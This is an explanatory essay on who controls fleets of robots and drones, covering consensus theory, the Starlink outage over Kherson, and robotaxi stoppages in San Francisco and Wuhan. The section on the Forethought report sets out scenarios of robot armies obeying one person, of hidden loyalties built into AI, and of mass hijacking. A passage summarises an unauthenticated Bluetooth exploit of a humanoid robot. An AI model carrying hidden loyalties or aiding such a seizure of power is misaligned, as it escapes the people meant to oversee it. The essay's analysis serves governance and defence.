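# Decentralized control over fleets of robots and other embodied AI agents

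## What there is to decentralize: powers, keys and failures

Control over a group of robots is decentralized when no single person, company or cryptographic key can start, stop, redirect or retrain all of them. Embodied AI agents are robots, drones or driverless cars whose actions are chosen by AI software. A fleet is a large group of these machines that share software, communications or an operator. Who should control a fleet is partly a matter of law and ownership. The technical side draws on distributed computing, the branch of computer science that studies how separate computers can reach one decision when some of them break down or send false messages.

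Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots on the sidewalks of one city. Serve Robotics, an American firm that had more than 2,000 such robots at the end of 2025, describes their working day in its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to the US securities regulator. The robots leave a depot, carry orders until evening, and return for charging, maintenance and any upgrades. Remote supervisors watch them over mobile connections and help at crossings or when a robot cannot find a way through. This routine depends on five separate control powers: starting the machines, stopping them, giving them tasks, changing their software, and changing who holds these powers.

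### Who holds the five powers today

Starting is the simple one. The operator has the machines in its depot each morning, and they go out when its staff deploy them.

The power to stop a single robot is much more widely spread. A remote supervisor can take it over, its own software brakes for obstacles, and a passer-by can block or shove it. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. Local override is the power of someone near a machine, or responsible for the place it is in, to stop or move it without its operator's consent. On a sidewalk, people exercise it mostly by physical force. Rojas also reports that one operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three at the start. At 20 robots each, 50 operators would supervise 1,000, and stopping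 the whole fleet within seconds would realistically require a command from the company's servers.

Several companies already share the power to assign tasks. The delivery platforms Uber Eats and DoorDash receive status reports from Serve's robots and send them delivery requests, which set a robot's destination but don't let the platform steer it. The customer can unlock the cargo with an app or a code but cannot send the robot anywhere.

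The most far-reaching power is the ability to change the software. The vendor usually holds this power and exercises it through its cloud or, where the robots return to a depot at night, at the depot. The software has two parts. The learned policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does, and the rule set is the explicit limits and permissions a robot checks before it acts. In December 2026, according to Rojas, Serve introduced a single learned policy in place of hand-coded navigation rules. Whoever can install such a policy determines how every robot behaves at every curb without sending any of them a command. They could also install software that accepts commands from someone else.

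The last power is the power to change who holds the others. A company's administrators use it day to day when they add or remove accounts and keys, but the owners have authority over the administrators and can sell the company. A scheme that protects a fleet against a stolen key may offer no protection against a sale. Serve Robotics' technology began in 2017 as a project inside the delivery company Postmates, came under Uber when Uber bought Postmates in 2020, and went to Serve in 2021. In January 2026 Serve acquired Diligent Robotics, and that one deal made it the operator of all the Moxi robots, which carry medicines and lab samples around hospitals and get into secured areas through badge readers.

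Researchers have divided some of these powers further. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for robots that ask one another for work, separates the authority to request an action from the authority to execute it, to override another robot's schedule, and to demand a record of what happened. If robot A may give orders to B, and B to C, that does not give A authority over C, so an attacker who takes over A does not automatically gain control of C. When a robot loses its authority, the change takes effect at its next request, and an action already under way runs to its end. A fleet therefore needs a way to stop a robot as well as a way to withdraw its permission.

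### Many computers, one key

A fleet can spread its computation across many robots while authority over it stays in one place. Drones might keep their distance from each other, divide up a search area and cover for a failed member, all through short-range messages and with no central planner. But if every drone accepts any command signed with one particular key, whoever has that key commands the swarm. Conversely, one server could plan every route for 1,000 robots and still be unable to send them out until the operator and the city had both approved. Engineers call either arrangement "decentralized", which causes a good deal of confusion.

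*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues for an asymmetry of this kind in systems where AI agents' work takes effect only after an authority has checked it. The agents may be numerous, out of date or temporarily disconnected, but the authority must keep its decisions in one order, and work pauses if agents cannot reach it. The paper rejects letting agents act on a remembered permission, because that replaces a visible outage with records that diverge unnoticed.

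However, a single order of decisions can have more than one owner. Several parties, each with its own computer, can keep a shared record of which commands are in force. They need a way to tell who sent each message and a voting rule that still works when some members fail.

### What a signature proves

Robots use digital signatures to identify who issued a command. Each key holder has two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have, including every robot. To sign a command, the holder's computer computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the command, and then uses the private key to compute a signature on that digest. A robot with the public key can check that the signature matches the command, but neither the robot nor an eavesdropper can produce such a signature. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov,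 1999) states the underlying assumptions that an attacker lacks the computing power to forge a signature or to find two messages with the same digest. An attacker can still record a genuine command and replay it later, so each command also needs a number or a time stamp that robots accept only once.

A valid signature therefore proves that a particular private key signed this exact message. It doesn't show who was using the key or whether the order was a good idea. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large AI models, would require a robot that receives a claim from another robot to establish who issued it, whether the issuer has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. A signature addresses only the first of these requirements. A fleet can also require k-of-n approval,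 meaning valid signatures from at least k of n named key holders, so that one stolen key is not enough to authorize an order.

### Members that stop and members that lie

In a crash failure, a participant works correctly until it stops. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including sending false messages or sending different messages to different peers. A hacked server, a machine with a bizarre fault and a key holder who takes bribes can all be Byzantine participants, and the same mathematics applies to each. The difficult cases are participants that appear to be working correctly. For example, a computer may confirm that it has recorded a change and then discard it.

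Suppose n controllers, run by different parties, jointly record whether the fleet may run, and up to f of them may fail. How large must n be?

A group needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashes, as *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) explains. The group must be able to act without replies from f members, because those may have crashed. But they may only be slow, and f of the members that did reply may crash later. At least f + 1 members must therefore take part in each decision, so that at least one survives with a record of it. Adding the f that did not reply gives 2f + 1.

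Byzantine failures cost more. The group must again be able to proceed with n − f answers. If the silent members are honest and merely slow, then f of the answers may come from cheats, which leaves n − 2f honest ones. Castro and Liskov require the honest answers to outnumber the dishonest:

n − 2f > f, and so n ≥ 3f + 1.

A quorum is the smallest set of participants whose agreement counts as a decision of the whole group. When n = 3f + 1, a quorum has n − f = 2f + 1 members.

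In the smallest case, f = 1 and n = 4, and a quorum is three controllers. Any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so at least one is honest. If one quorum has settled on "run" as order number 57, a quorum for "stop" as order number 57 would need that honest controller to vote both ways. It will not, so "stop" cannot get a quorum. Liskov describes the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". In general, two quorums share at least (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, one more than the maximum number of Byzantine controllers.

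*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proves that no software can guarantee agreement among three controllers when one may be Byzantine, unless the network guarantees timely delivery. Suppose controller P starts out in favour of "run", R starts out in favour of "stop", and Q is Byzantine. Q acts as a supporter of "run" towards P and as a supporter of "stop" towards R, while messages between P and R are slow. P cannot tell whether R is slow or has crashed. Since the system has to survive one failure, P cannot wait forever, so it decides on "run". R decides on "stop" for the same reason. Signatures do not help, because Q signs both sets of messages with its own valid key, and P and R discover the contradiction only when they compare those messages, after both have decided.

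The proof depends on those slow messages. If every message is sure to arrive within a known time, and the computers also keep pace with one another, then signed protocols can tolerate any number of faults, as Dwork and colleagues note. A city's mobile network can't guarantee such delivery times. If no limit on delay ever holds, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one member may crash. Practical systems assume network conditions between these two extremes. Their honest members never reach contradictory decisions, however bad the network gets, but they are sure to reach a decision only once messages flow at a reasonable pace again. A bad enough network can therefore delay an order for a fleet to stop for as long as the trouble lasts.

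The bound limits the number of failures, f, but doesn't account for how likely they are to happen together, which matters more for robots than the algebra. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. For this to hold under attack, they say, each member should run different code and a different operating system, with a different root password and a different administrator. A thousand identical robots meet none of these conditions. One flaw in their common software could turn all of them Byzantine at once, so a vote among them protects against a few broken robots but hardly at all against a bad update. Four controllers in one company's cloud, under one administrator, are not much better. The protection depends on how many separately run systems and separately held keys there are.

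Controllers can also agree on a harmful order. If a client with valid access sends one, the honest controllers will all record it in the same place. Castro and Liskov give the example of a client that writes garbage into a shared file, and they rely on access control to limit the damage. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers of multi-robot systems assume by default that some members are Byzantine, and they find that trust between robots has been studied comparatively little.

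### The robot that nobody can reach

All this assumes that decisions reach the machines. A partition is a break in communications that leaves groups of machines or controllers unable to reach one another, and it is routine for a robot that drives into an underground garage. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats a permission that an agent carries as a cached copy of a decision made earlier, somewhere else. Revoking the permission writes a new value at the source, but each agent reads its own copy, which may be out of date.

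The CAP theorem applies to the problem in that form. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch defined the three terms precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency means the system behaves as if a single machine handled one operation at a time, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns the value written or a later one. Availability means every request to a working node eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

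Their short proof applies directly to robots. Suppose the stored value is the fleet's permission, initially "may run", and a partition separates the controllers from a robot. The controllers write "revoked", and availability requires this write to complete even though no message can cross the partition. When the robot then looks up its permission, availability requires that it get an answer. Everything on the robot's side is the same as if nobody had revoked anything, so the answer is "may run", but consistency requires "revoked". Adding controllers on the far side, or more signatures, doesn't change the result because none of them reach the robot.

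Gilbert and Lynch prove the same impossibility for networks in which every node has a timer and each message either arrives within a known time or is lost. The timer does help a little. If a robot has received no reply after twice the maximum delivery time plus the processing time, it can conclude that a message was lost. Without a timer, it could not tell a lost message from a late one. A robot cut off by a partition can therefore tell that its permission is in doubt, but not whether the permission still stands. It can either stop, which gives up availability, or continue under the old permission, which gives up consistency.

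Designers can make permissions expire after a set time (a lease) or a set number of actions, which limits the damage an agent can do by carrying on after its permission is revoked. In Parakhin's simulation of fast software agents, an agent whose permission lasted 60 time steps performed 6,000 unauthorized operations after revocation, while one whose permission covered 50 operations performed 50. Robots act far more slowly, but each of their actions can hurt somebody.

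Whether to give up consistency or availability depends on what the machine is doing. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) compares two cases from driving. Autonomous cars negotiating their way through a four-way intersection must all agree on its state before any of them enters, so they should wait when the network is slow. A brake pedal must work at once, even if the car's vision system has not yet reported what is ahead. The paper also treats a network partition as the extreme case of delay, and delays over wide-area networks can reach tens of seconds, so a fleet faces a mild form of this choice whenever its connection is poor. A delivery robot that loses its connection in the depot can safely stay there, but one that loses it halfway across a street should finish crossing before it stops.

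### Capture and coordination failure

Any division of the five powers can fail in two ways. In capture, one party, insider or outsider, gains use of a power against the will of others entitled to a say. In coordination failure, a needed action happens late, inconsistently or not at all because the parties or machines could not agree or communicate. Each power in each fleet therefore raises two questions. Whom would someone have to rob, bribe, hack or buy to use it? Would the action still happen in time, and on all the machines, if some of the rightful holders were asleep, dishonest or out of reach?

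Most remedies for one danger worsen the other. Requiring an extra signature means a thief must steal one more key, but it also makes legitimate operators wait for one more person. A robot allowed to work for an hour without contact will not stop in the road when a mobile network fails, but during that hour it will also keep acting on a permission its owners have withdrawn. The right balance may differ between powers. A wrongful stop may leave 1,000 robots blocking sidewalks until someone restarts them, but it would be visible within minutes. A wrongful change to the learned policy could go unnoticed for weeks.

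## Starlink over Kherson, 2022: one company's order stops another's drones

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX runs Starlink, an internet service that uses thousands of satellites in low orbit. Ukrainian troops carried its terminals, each about the size of a pizza box, to the front soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Drone operators used the connection to send surveillance video and locate targets, and long-range artillery units relied on it to aim.

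In July 2025 Reuters published an investigation (carried in full by Insurance Journal, 2025) into how the connection failed during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Three people familiar with the events said that in late September 2022 Musk told Michael Nicolls, a senior SpaceX engineer in California, to cut coverage over areas including Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to one of the three. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, and their hexagons on the company's internal coverage map went dark. Parts of Donetsk province, farther east, also lost service.

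Surveillance drones also lost their connection, and the artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the shutdown seems to have prevented the encirclement without stopping the campaign.

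The evidence for the outage is better than the evidence for the order. Two named witnesses who were in southern Ukraine at the time described losing the connection, though one remembered it being out for several hours and the other for several days. The account of the order comes from the three unnamed people. They believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a nuclear response from Russia, a fear some senior US officials shared. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify any error. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but in March 2025 he had written on X, "We would never do such a thing."

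A better-known story from the same month, about Crimea, is easy to confuse with this one. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had coverage there disabled to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had turned down a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. So SpaceX declined to extend its service to Crimea, whereas over Kherson, if Reuters' sources are right, it withdrew a service that soldiers were using in the middle of an operation.

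### A power to stop that came with the internet connection

Ukraine's army owned its drones, launched them and chose where they flew, both before and after the order from California. SpaceX cut the link between the drones' operators and everyone who needed their pictures. It would not have appeared on a list of everyone with a key or password to the drones. Of the five control powers, it held only a share of the power to stop, and only because the army had organized its work around SpaceX's network.

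Whether this was capture depends on who was entitled to a say, which was far from clear in September 2022. The service had begun, at least publicly, when Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, tweeted at Musk to ask for terminals, and Musk tweeted back 10 hours later that Starlink was active in Ukraine. SpaceX donated the first batch, and Musk put its spending on Ukraine at $100 million by the end of 2022. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said in February 2023 that it had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent this. On that view, SpaceX was setting the terms of its own service.

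But others were paying too. Poland shipped thousands of terminals in the first weeks of the war. By 2025 it had bought about 25,000, roughly half of all those in Ukraine, and was covering their subscriptions. According to Reuters, Musk gave the order to an engineer, who passed it to his staff, and nobody in Kyiv, Warsaw or Washington had to agree to it. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations. This is a fairly strong case of capture as defined here, even if Musk's fear of escalation was reasonable.

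The troops also had no way of knowing why they had lost service. A terminal looks much the same to its user whether it lost service through a fault, through sabotage or because its supplier switched it off, and in the first days people who lost their connection suspected all three. Each cause calls for a different response. A unit might wait out a fault, but waiting is useless if someone has decided to cut it off.

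In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay SpaceX for Starlink coverage in Ukraine. Neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they restrict shutdowns. A contract can deter a shutdown by making it expensive or unlawful, but SpaceX would still be physically able to carry one out. Musk described this power accurately in March 2025, when he wrote of Ukraine's army, "Their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off."

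### Accidents, and a list of permitted terminals

The same dependency can cause trouble without anyone giving an order. In July 2025 a fault in Starlink's internal software took the service down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander posted that it was down "across the entire front" and reported two and a half hours later that it was back.

The following month, another global outage left two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats adrift off California and halted a test for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report in Marine Link (2026) that drew on internal Navy documents. Starlink problems also disrupted other Navy tests. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes a Navy finding that Starlink showed "limitations under multiple-vehicle load", which suggests that a connection adequate for a few boats may not support a fleet. A contract clause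 about deliberate shutdowns would not have helped in any of these cases.

By early 2026 Ukraine had the opposite problem, because Russian forces had begun to install Starlink terminals on attack drones (The Record, *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones*). Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in a statement reported by The Insider that these drones were hard to stop because they fly low, resist electronic jamming, and let a distant operator steer them in real time. He called a "whitelist" of authorized terminals the only technical solution.

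In February, the Ukrainian government adopted a scheme under which only authorized Starlink terminals work in the country. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Countering russian drones* that it runs the scheme in coordination with SpaceX. Kolomychenko (2026) reports that SpaceX began to deactivate terminals that users had not registered in either DELTA, a military communication platform, or Diia, the state's app for public services.

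The scheme apparently hurt the Russian army. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian command and control had suffered and assaults had become less frequent along parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The claim deserves some caution because it comes from one unnamed source on one side of the war, who spoke only days after the cutoff.

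The scheme also left some rightful users, the people it was meant to protect, without a connection. This was a small coordination failure, since officials added terminals to the list in batches and some users were still waiting for theirs to be added. In answers to common questions, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners whose terminals still did not work that the list so far covered details submitted by the end of 3 February and that the next batch would follow shortly. Most of the service centres that handled registrations in person were running on backup power after Russian strikes on the energy grid.

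Ukraine's government now has a say in who may use Starlink on its territory, which it lacked in 2022. Its list keeps an enemy from using the service, but only because SpaceX disconnects the terminals Ukraine leaves off it. SpaceX is still physically able to disconnect terminals that are on the list, so the scheme doesn't protect Ukraine against SpaceX itself.

An outsider who neither supplies nor runs a machine may be able to gain much more than the power to stop it. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) that on firmware up to version 1.5.2, an attacker within Bluetooth range could run any code with full privileges, without pairing or a password. The attacker could then control the computer that runs the robot's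 movement, cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme says that one hacked G1 could pass the attack on to the next, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. In July, Unitree had closed a related hole in its cloud service that exposed other owners' robots. The day after Laflamme's disclosure, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the remaining flaws. Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

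### When nobody in the chain can refuse

Musk needed an engineer to pass on the Kherson order and staff to act on it. The decision shocked some SpaceX employees, and in principle the engineer and staff could have refused. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on what happens when such people are no longer needed.

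The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their decisions, and any of these people may refuse. Forethought notes that soldiers often refuse orders to assist in coups. It also gives a civilian example, the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would provide this check only if someone had designed them to. If enough of the robots obeyed one person, that person could therefore seize power with hardly any human supporters.

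This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country is rising and officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry. They have the robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. Two other routes are more sinister. An executive at an AI developer could build hidden loyalties into the systems, or someone with exclusive access to powerful hacking tools could take over many robots at once.

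This argument about the future rests on invented scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. It assumes that AI outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategy and cyberattack, and that military robots are widely used. It doesn't require robots to have replaced every soldier, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

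Kherson is an awkward case for the argument, since people were in the chain and, as far as Reuters could establish, they complied. One incident cannot show how often people refuse, but it suggests that refusal depends heavily on what people are asked to do and how much of it they can see. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what obeying means, while an engineer turning off cells on a map, thousands of miles from the front, may not know which unit is about to lose its connection or what it is doing. Human refusal was probably always a weaker check on the power to stop machines than on the power to send them against people.

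Forethought's first remedy is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, so that the AI itself provides the missing check. Forethought acknowledges several difficulties with this. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal. A robot also knows less about current events than a soldier does, so a commander could more easily deceive it with false news. If the robots deferred to a committee that interprets the law, the committee could stage the coup instead.

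The second remedy is to divide authority, and Forethought describes two ways to do this. One keeps the existing chain of command and puts each small group of robots under its own junior officer, so that a general can move a large force only by going through many people. The other lets a large force act as a single unit but requires several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes in objectives would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto.

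The third is to buy military systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupt supplier cannot subvert the whole force. Those suppliers must also use AI from different developers, or a single developer could subvert all their systems.

Forethought also proposes an emergency remote off switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. This would be useful against robots that had joined a coup. But SpaceX had roughly this power over Kherson, and whoever controlled the switch could disarm a country during an invasion. The switch therefore needs as much protection against capture as the robots do.

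### One accountable commander, or several suppliers

Many people would object that the remedy for Musk's power is to give it to a commander, one identifiable officer who gives the orders and answers for them. US senators leaned this way when they looked into Starlink's role in Ukraine in September 2023. Senator Jack Reed said that neither Musk nor anyone else outside government should have "the last word" on the country's security, Fortune (2023) reported, and he and others asked why a government official had not made the decision. They were troubled by who had decided, and did not ask for more people to share the decision. A government can dismiss a commander, and a court can try one. If five officers must approve every order, each can blame the other four when something goes wrong, and getting all five approvals may take too long in combat.

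This is a serious objection, but it depends on two conditions. First, other people must find out what the commander did. Reuters published its account of the Kherson order almost three years after the event, and during the outage even the army that lost its connection did not know the cause. Second, somebody must still be able to impose the consequences. Courts and parliaments ultimately depend on people with weapons to back them, so a commander whose robots obey nobody else could ignore both institutions. A single accountable commander is therefore a reasonable safeguard against careless or self-interested orders if others can see the records, but a poor safeguard against a coup.

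The objection also applies mainly to group approval. If junior officers each control a few robots, there is still a commander who is fully responsible, as in armies today. But a force organized this way still needs many officers, so armies would lose part of the saving that made robots attractive.

Another objection to adding suppliers is that each one gives attackers another way in. Robot security is weak enough to give this objection some force. In December 2026, hackers linked to the DEF CON conference launched a public database of security flaws. It contains 255 records of flaws specific to robots, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix.

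Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that any one supplier has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a given period, and that breaches are independent. With one supplier, there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker gains the whole fleet. With three suppliers that each provide a third of it, the chances are:

| Share of the fleet the attacker gains | One supplier | Three suppliers |
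|---|---|---|
| At least one third | 10% | 27.1% |
| At least two thirds | 10% | 2.8% |
| All of it | 10% | 0.1% |

On average the attacker gains a tenth of the fleet either way. Three suppliers make a partial loss more likely and a total loss very unlikely, so whether they help depends on how much of the fleet an attacker needs. If a few battalions can be enough for a coup, a third of a robot army might be too, and then the extra suppliers would increase the risk. Forethought's case depends on the other two thirds being able and willing to intervene, so somebody must have the authority to send them. With a single supplier, there might be no uncompromised robots left to send.

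The arithmetic also requires the suppliers to be independent, the same condition that Castro and Liskov set for their voting computers. Forethought worries that one leading developer's AI could end up designing most military systems and reusing the same software throughout, so that a few flaws would expose nearly all of them. Three drone brands built on one company's model may therefore count as a single supplier.

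The objection about extra entry points for attackers is much weaker for communications. If drones accept only commands signed with the army's own keys, a network that carries those commands can delay or drop them but cannot forge them. A second satellite network might let another company observe the army's traffic, but it would not let that company direct the drones. It would also have helped against the 2022 order and the 2025 software fault, as long as the army's equipment could switch between networks.

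The main obstacle is practical. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650. A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Kyiv was still exploring alternatives, but that these take time and money. With Starlink, the official said, "we have a working system". Poland already pays for a mix of military and commercial networks. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said in April 2025 that a country wants the best product at the best price in peacetime, but duplicate systems in wartime.

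## Robotaxis that stopped together: San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis blocked streets across San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025, and more than a hundred stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March 2026. Unlike the Starlink shutdown over Kherson, neither stoppage seems to have been deliberate. Each fleet had a single operator, which held almost all the control powers over it and so could act without anyone else's agreement. Both cases were still coordination failures, because the cars needed to get out of the way and many did so late or only after people came to move them.

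### San Francisco: cars that waited for an answer

The San Francisco cars belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

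The remote staff give advice and do not drive. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told a US senator that some of them could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training. A car stuck at an intersection therefore needed either a response from the remote staff or someone to retrieve it on site.

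Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers came more slowly, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.

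Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although Waymo notes that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of these. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars according to a summary of a March 2026 public hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The summary also includes a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to be a count of stops, not cars. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

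*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Dispatchers had sent the ambulance out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a team would arrive.

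At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for another fire. The city immediately told robotaxi companies to avoid the area and repeated the message five minutes later, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who had called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53. A third car had got in the way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the requests backed up, so the backlog cannot have caused every problem.

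Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of that time on hold. One call, including time on hold, lasted 53 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The overload therefore hampered the city's main way of telling Waymo where its cars were causing trouble.

SFMTA cautions that its staff were busy with emergencies and did not set out to record robotaxi problems, and that the power cut would have disrupted traffic even without the cars. It found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

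### How a backlog grows

A system like this can work well for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose a company has 40 remote staff and each request takes one person 30 seconds. Each person can clear two requests a minute, so the whole staff can clear 80. As long as fewer than 80 requests arrive each minute, and they arrive fairly evenly, hardly any car waits.

Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to 200 requests a minute. The backlog grows by 200 − 80 = 120 cars a minute, and after ten minutes 1,200 cars are waiting. The staff will need 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes to answer all of them, so the newest will wait 15 minutes.

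With 80 staff instead of 40, the last car to request help would wait two and a half minutes. Halving the number of requests would have the same effect. The backlog would still grow in either case. The company would need 100 staff to keep up with 200 requests a minute. The example also assumes a fleet of well over 1,200 cars, since a car that is already waiting does not send another request. In a smaller fleet, the backlog would stop growing once nearly every car was stuck.

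Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. If every car sent one question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

Remote staff may be able to handle the average rate of requests but not a spike. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before Waymo suspended its service, there would have been about 20 a minute, and ten people could have confirmed them all at 30 seconds per crossing. Waymo blames a "concentrated spike" in requests, but did not state in its filing how many requests there were or how long each one took. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

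Waymo has made two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so the company can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask fewer questions. Waymo told the hearing that it had also increased training for its hotline staff and begun to sort operational problems by priority.

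### Wuhan: an outage without a published cause

Wuhan's police began receiving reports of stalled cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number affected at 100 or more. Some had stopped in the middle lane of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web (2026). The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

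*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped in one of the worst places available, an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, so it could apparently still move, at least by then.

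Another passenger read on the screen that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but when the passenger pressed the emergency button, an employee answered within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The employee blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger got out and walked away.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their connection and that this had triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were.

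No official cause seems to have come out since. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), a 27 November article on Baidu's expansion plans, describes the stoppage and the months of corrective work that followed but gives no cause.

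"System failure" could mean a lost connection, a faulty instruction from a server, or an intrusion, and preventing a repeat would take different measures in each case. A second mobile network might have kept the cars going if they lost their connection, but it would not have helped against a faulty instruction, which it would have delivered too.

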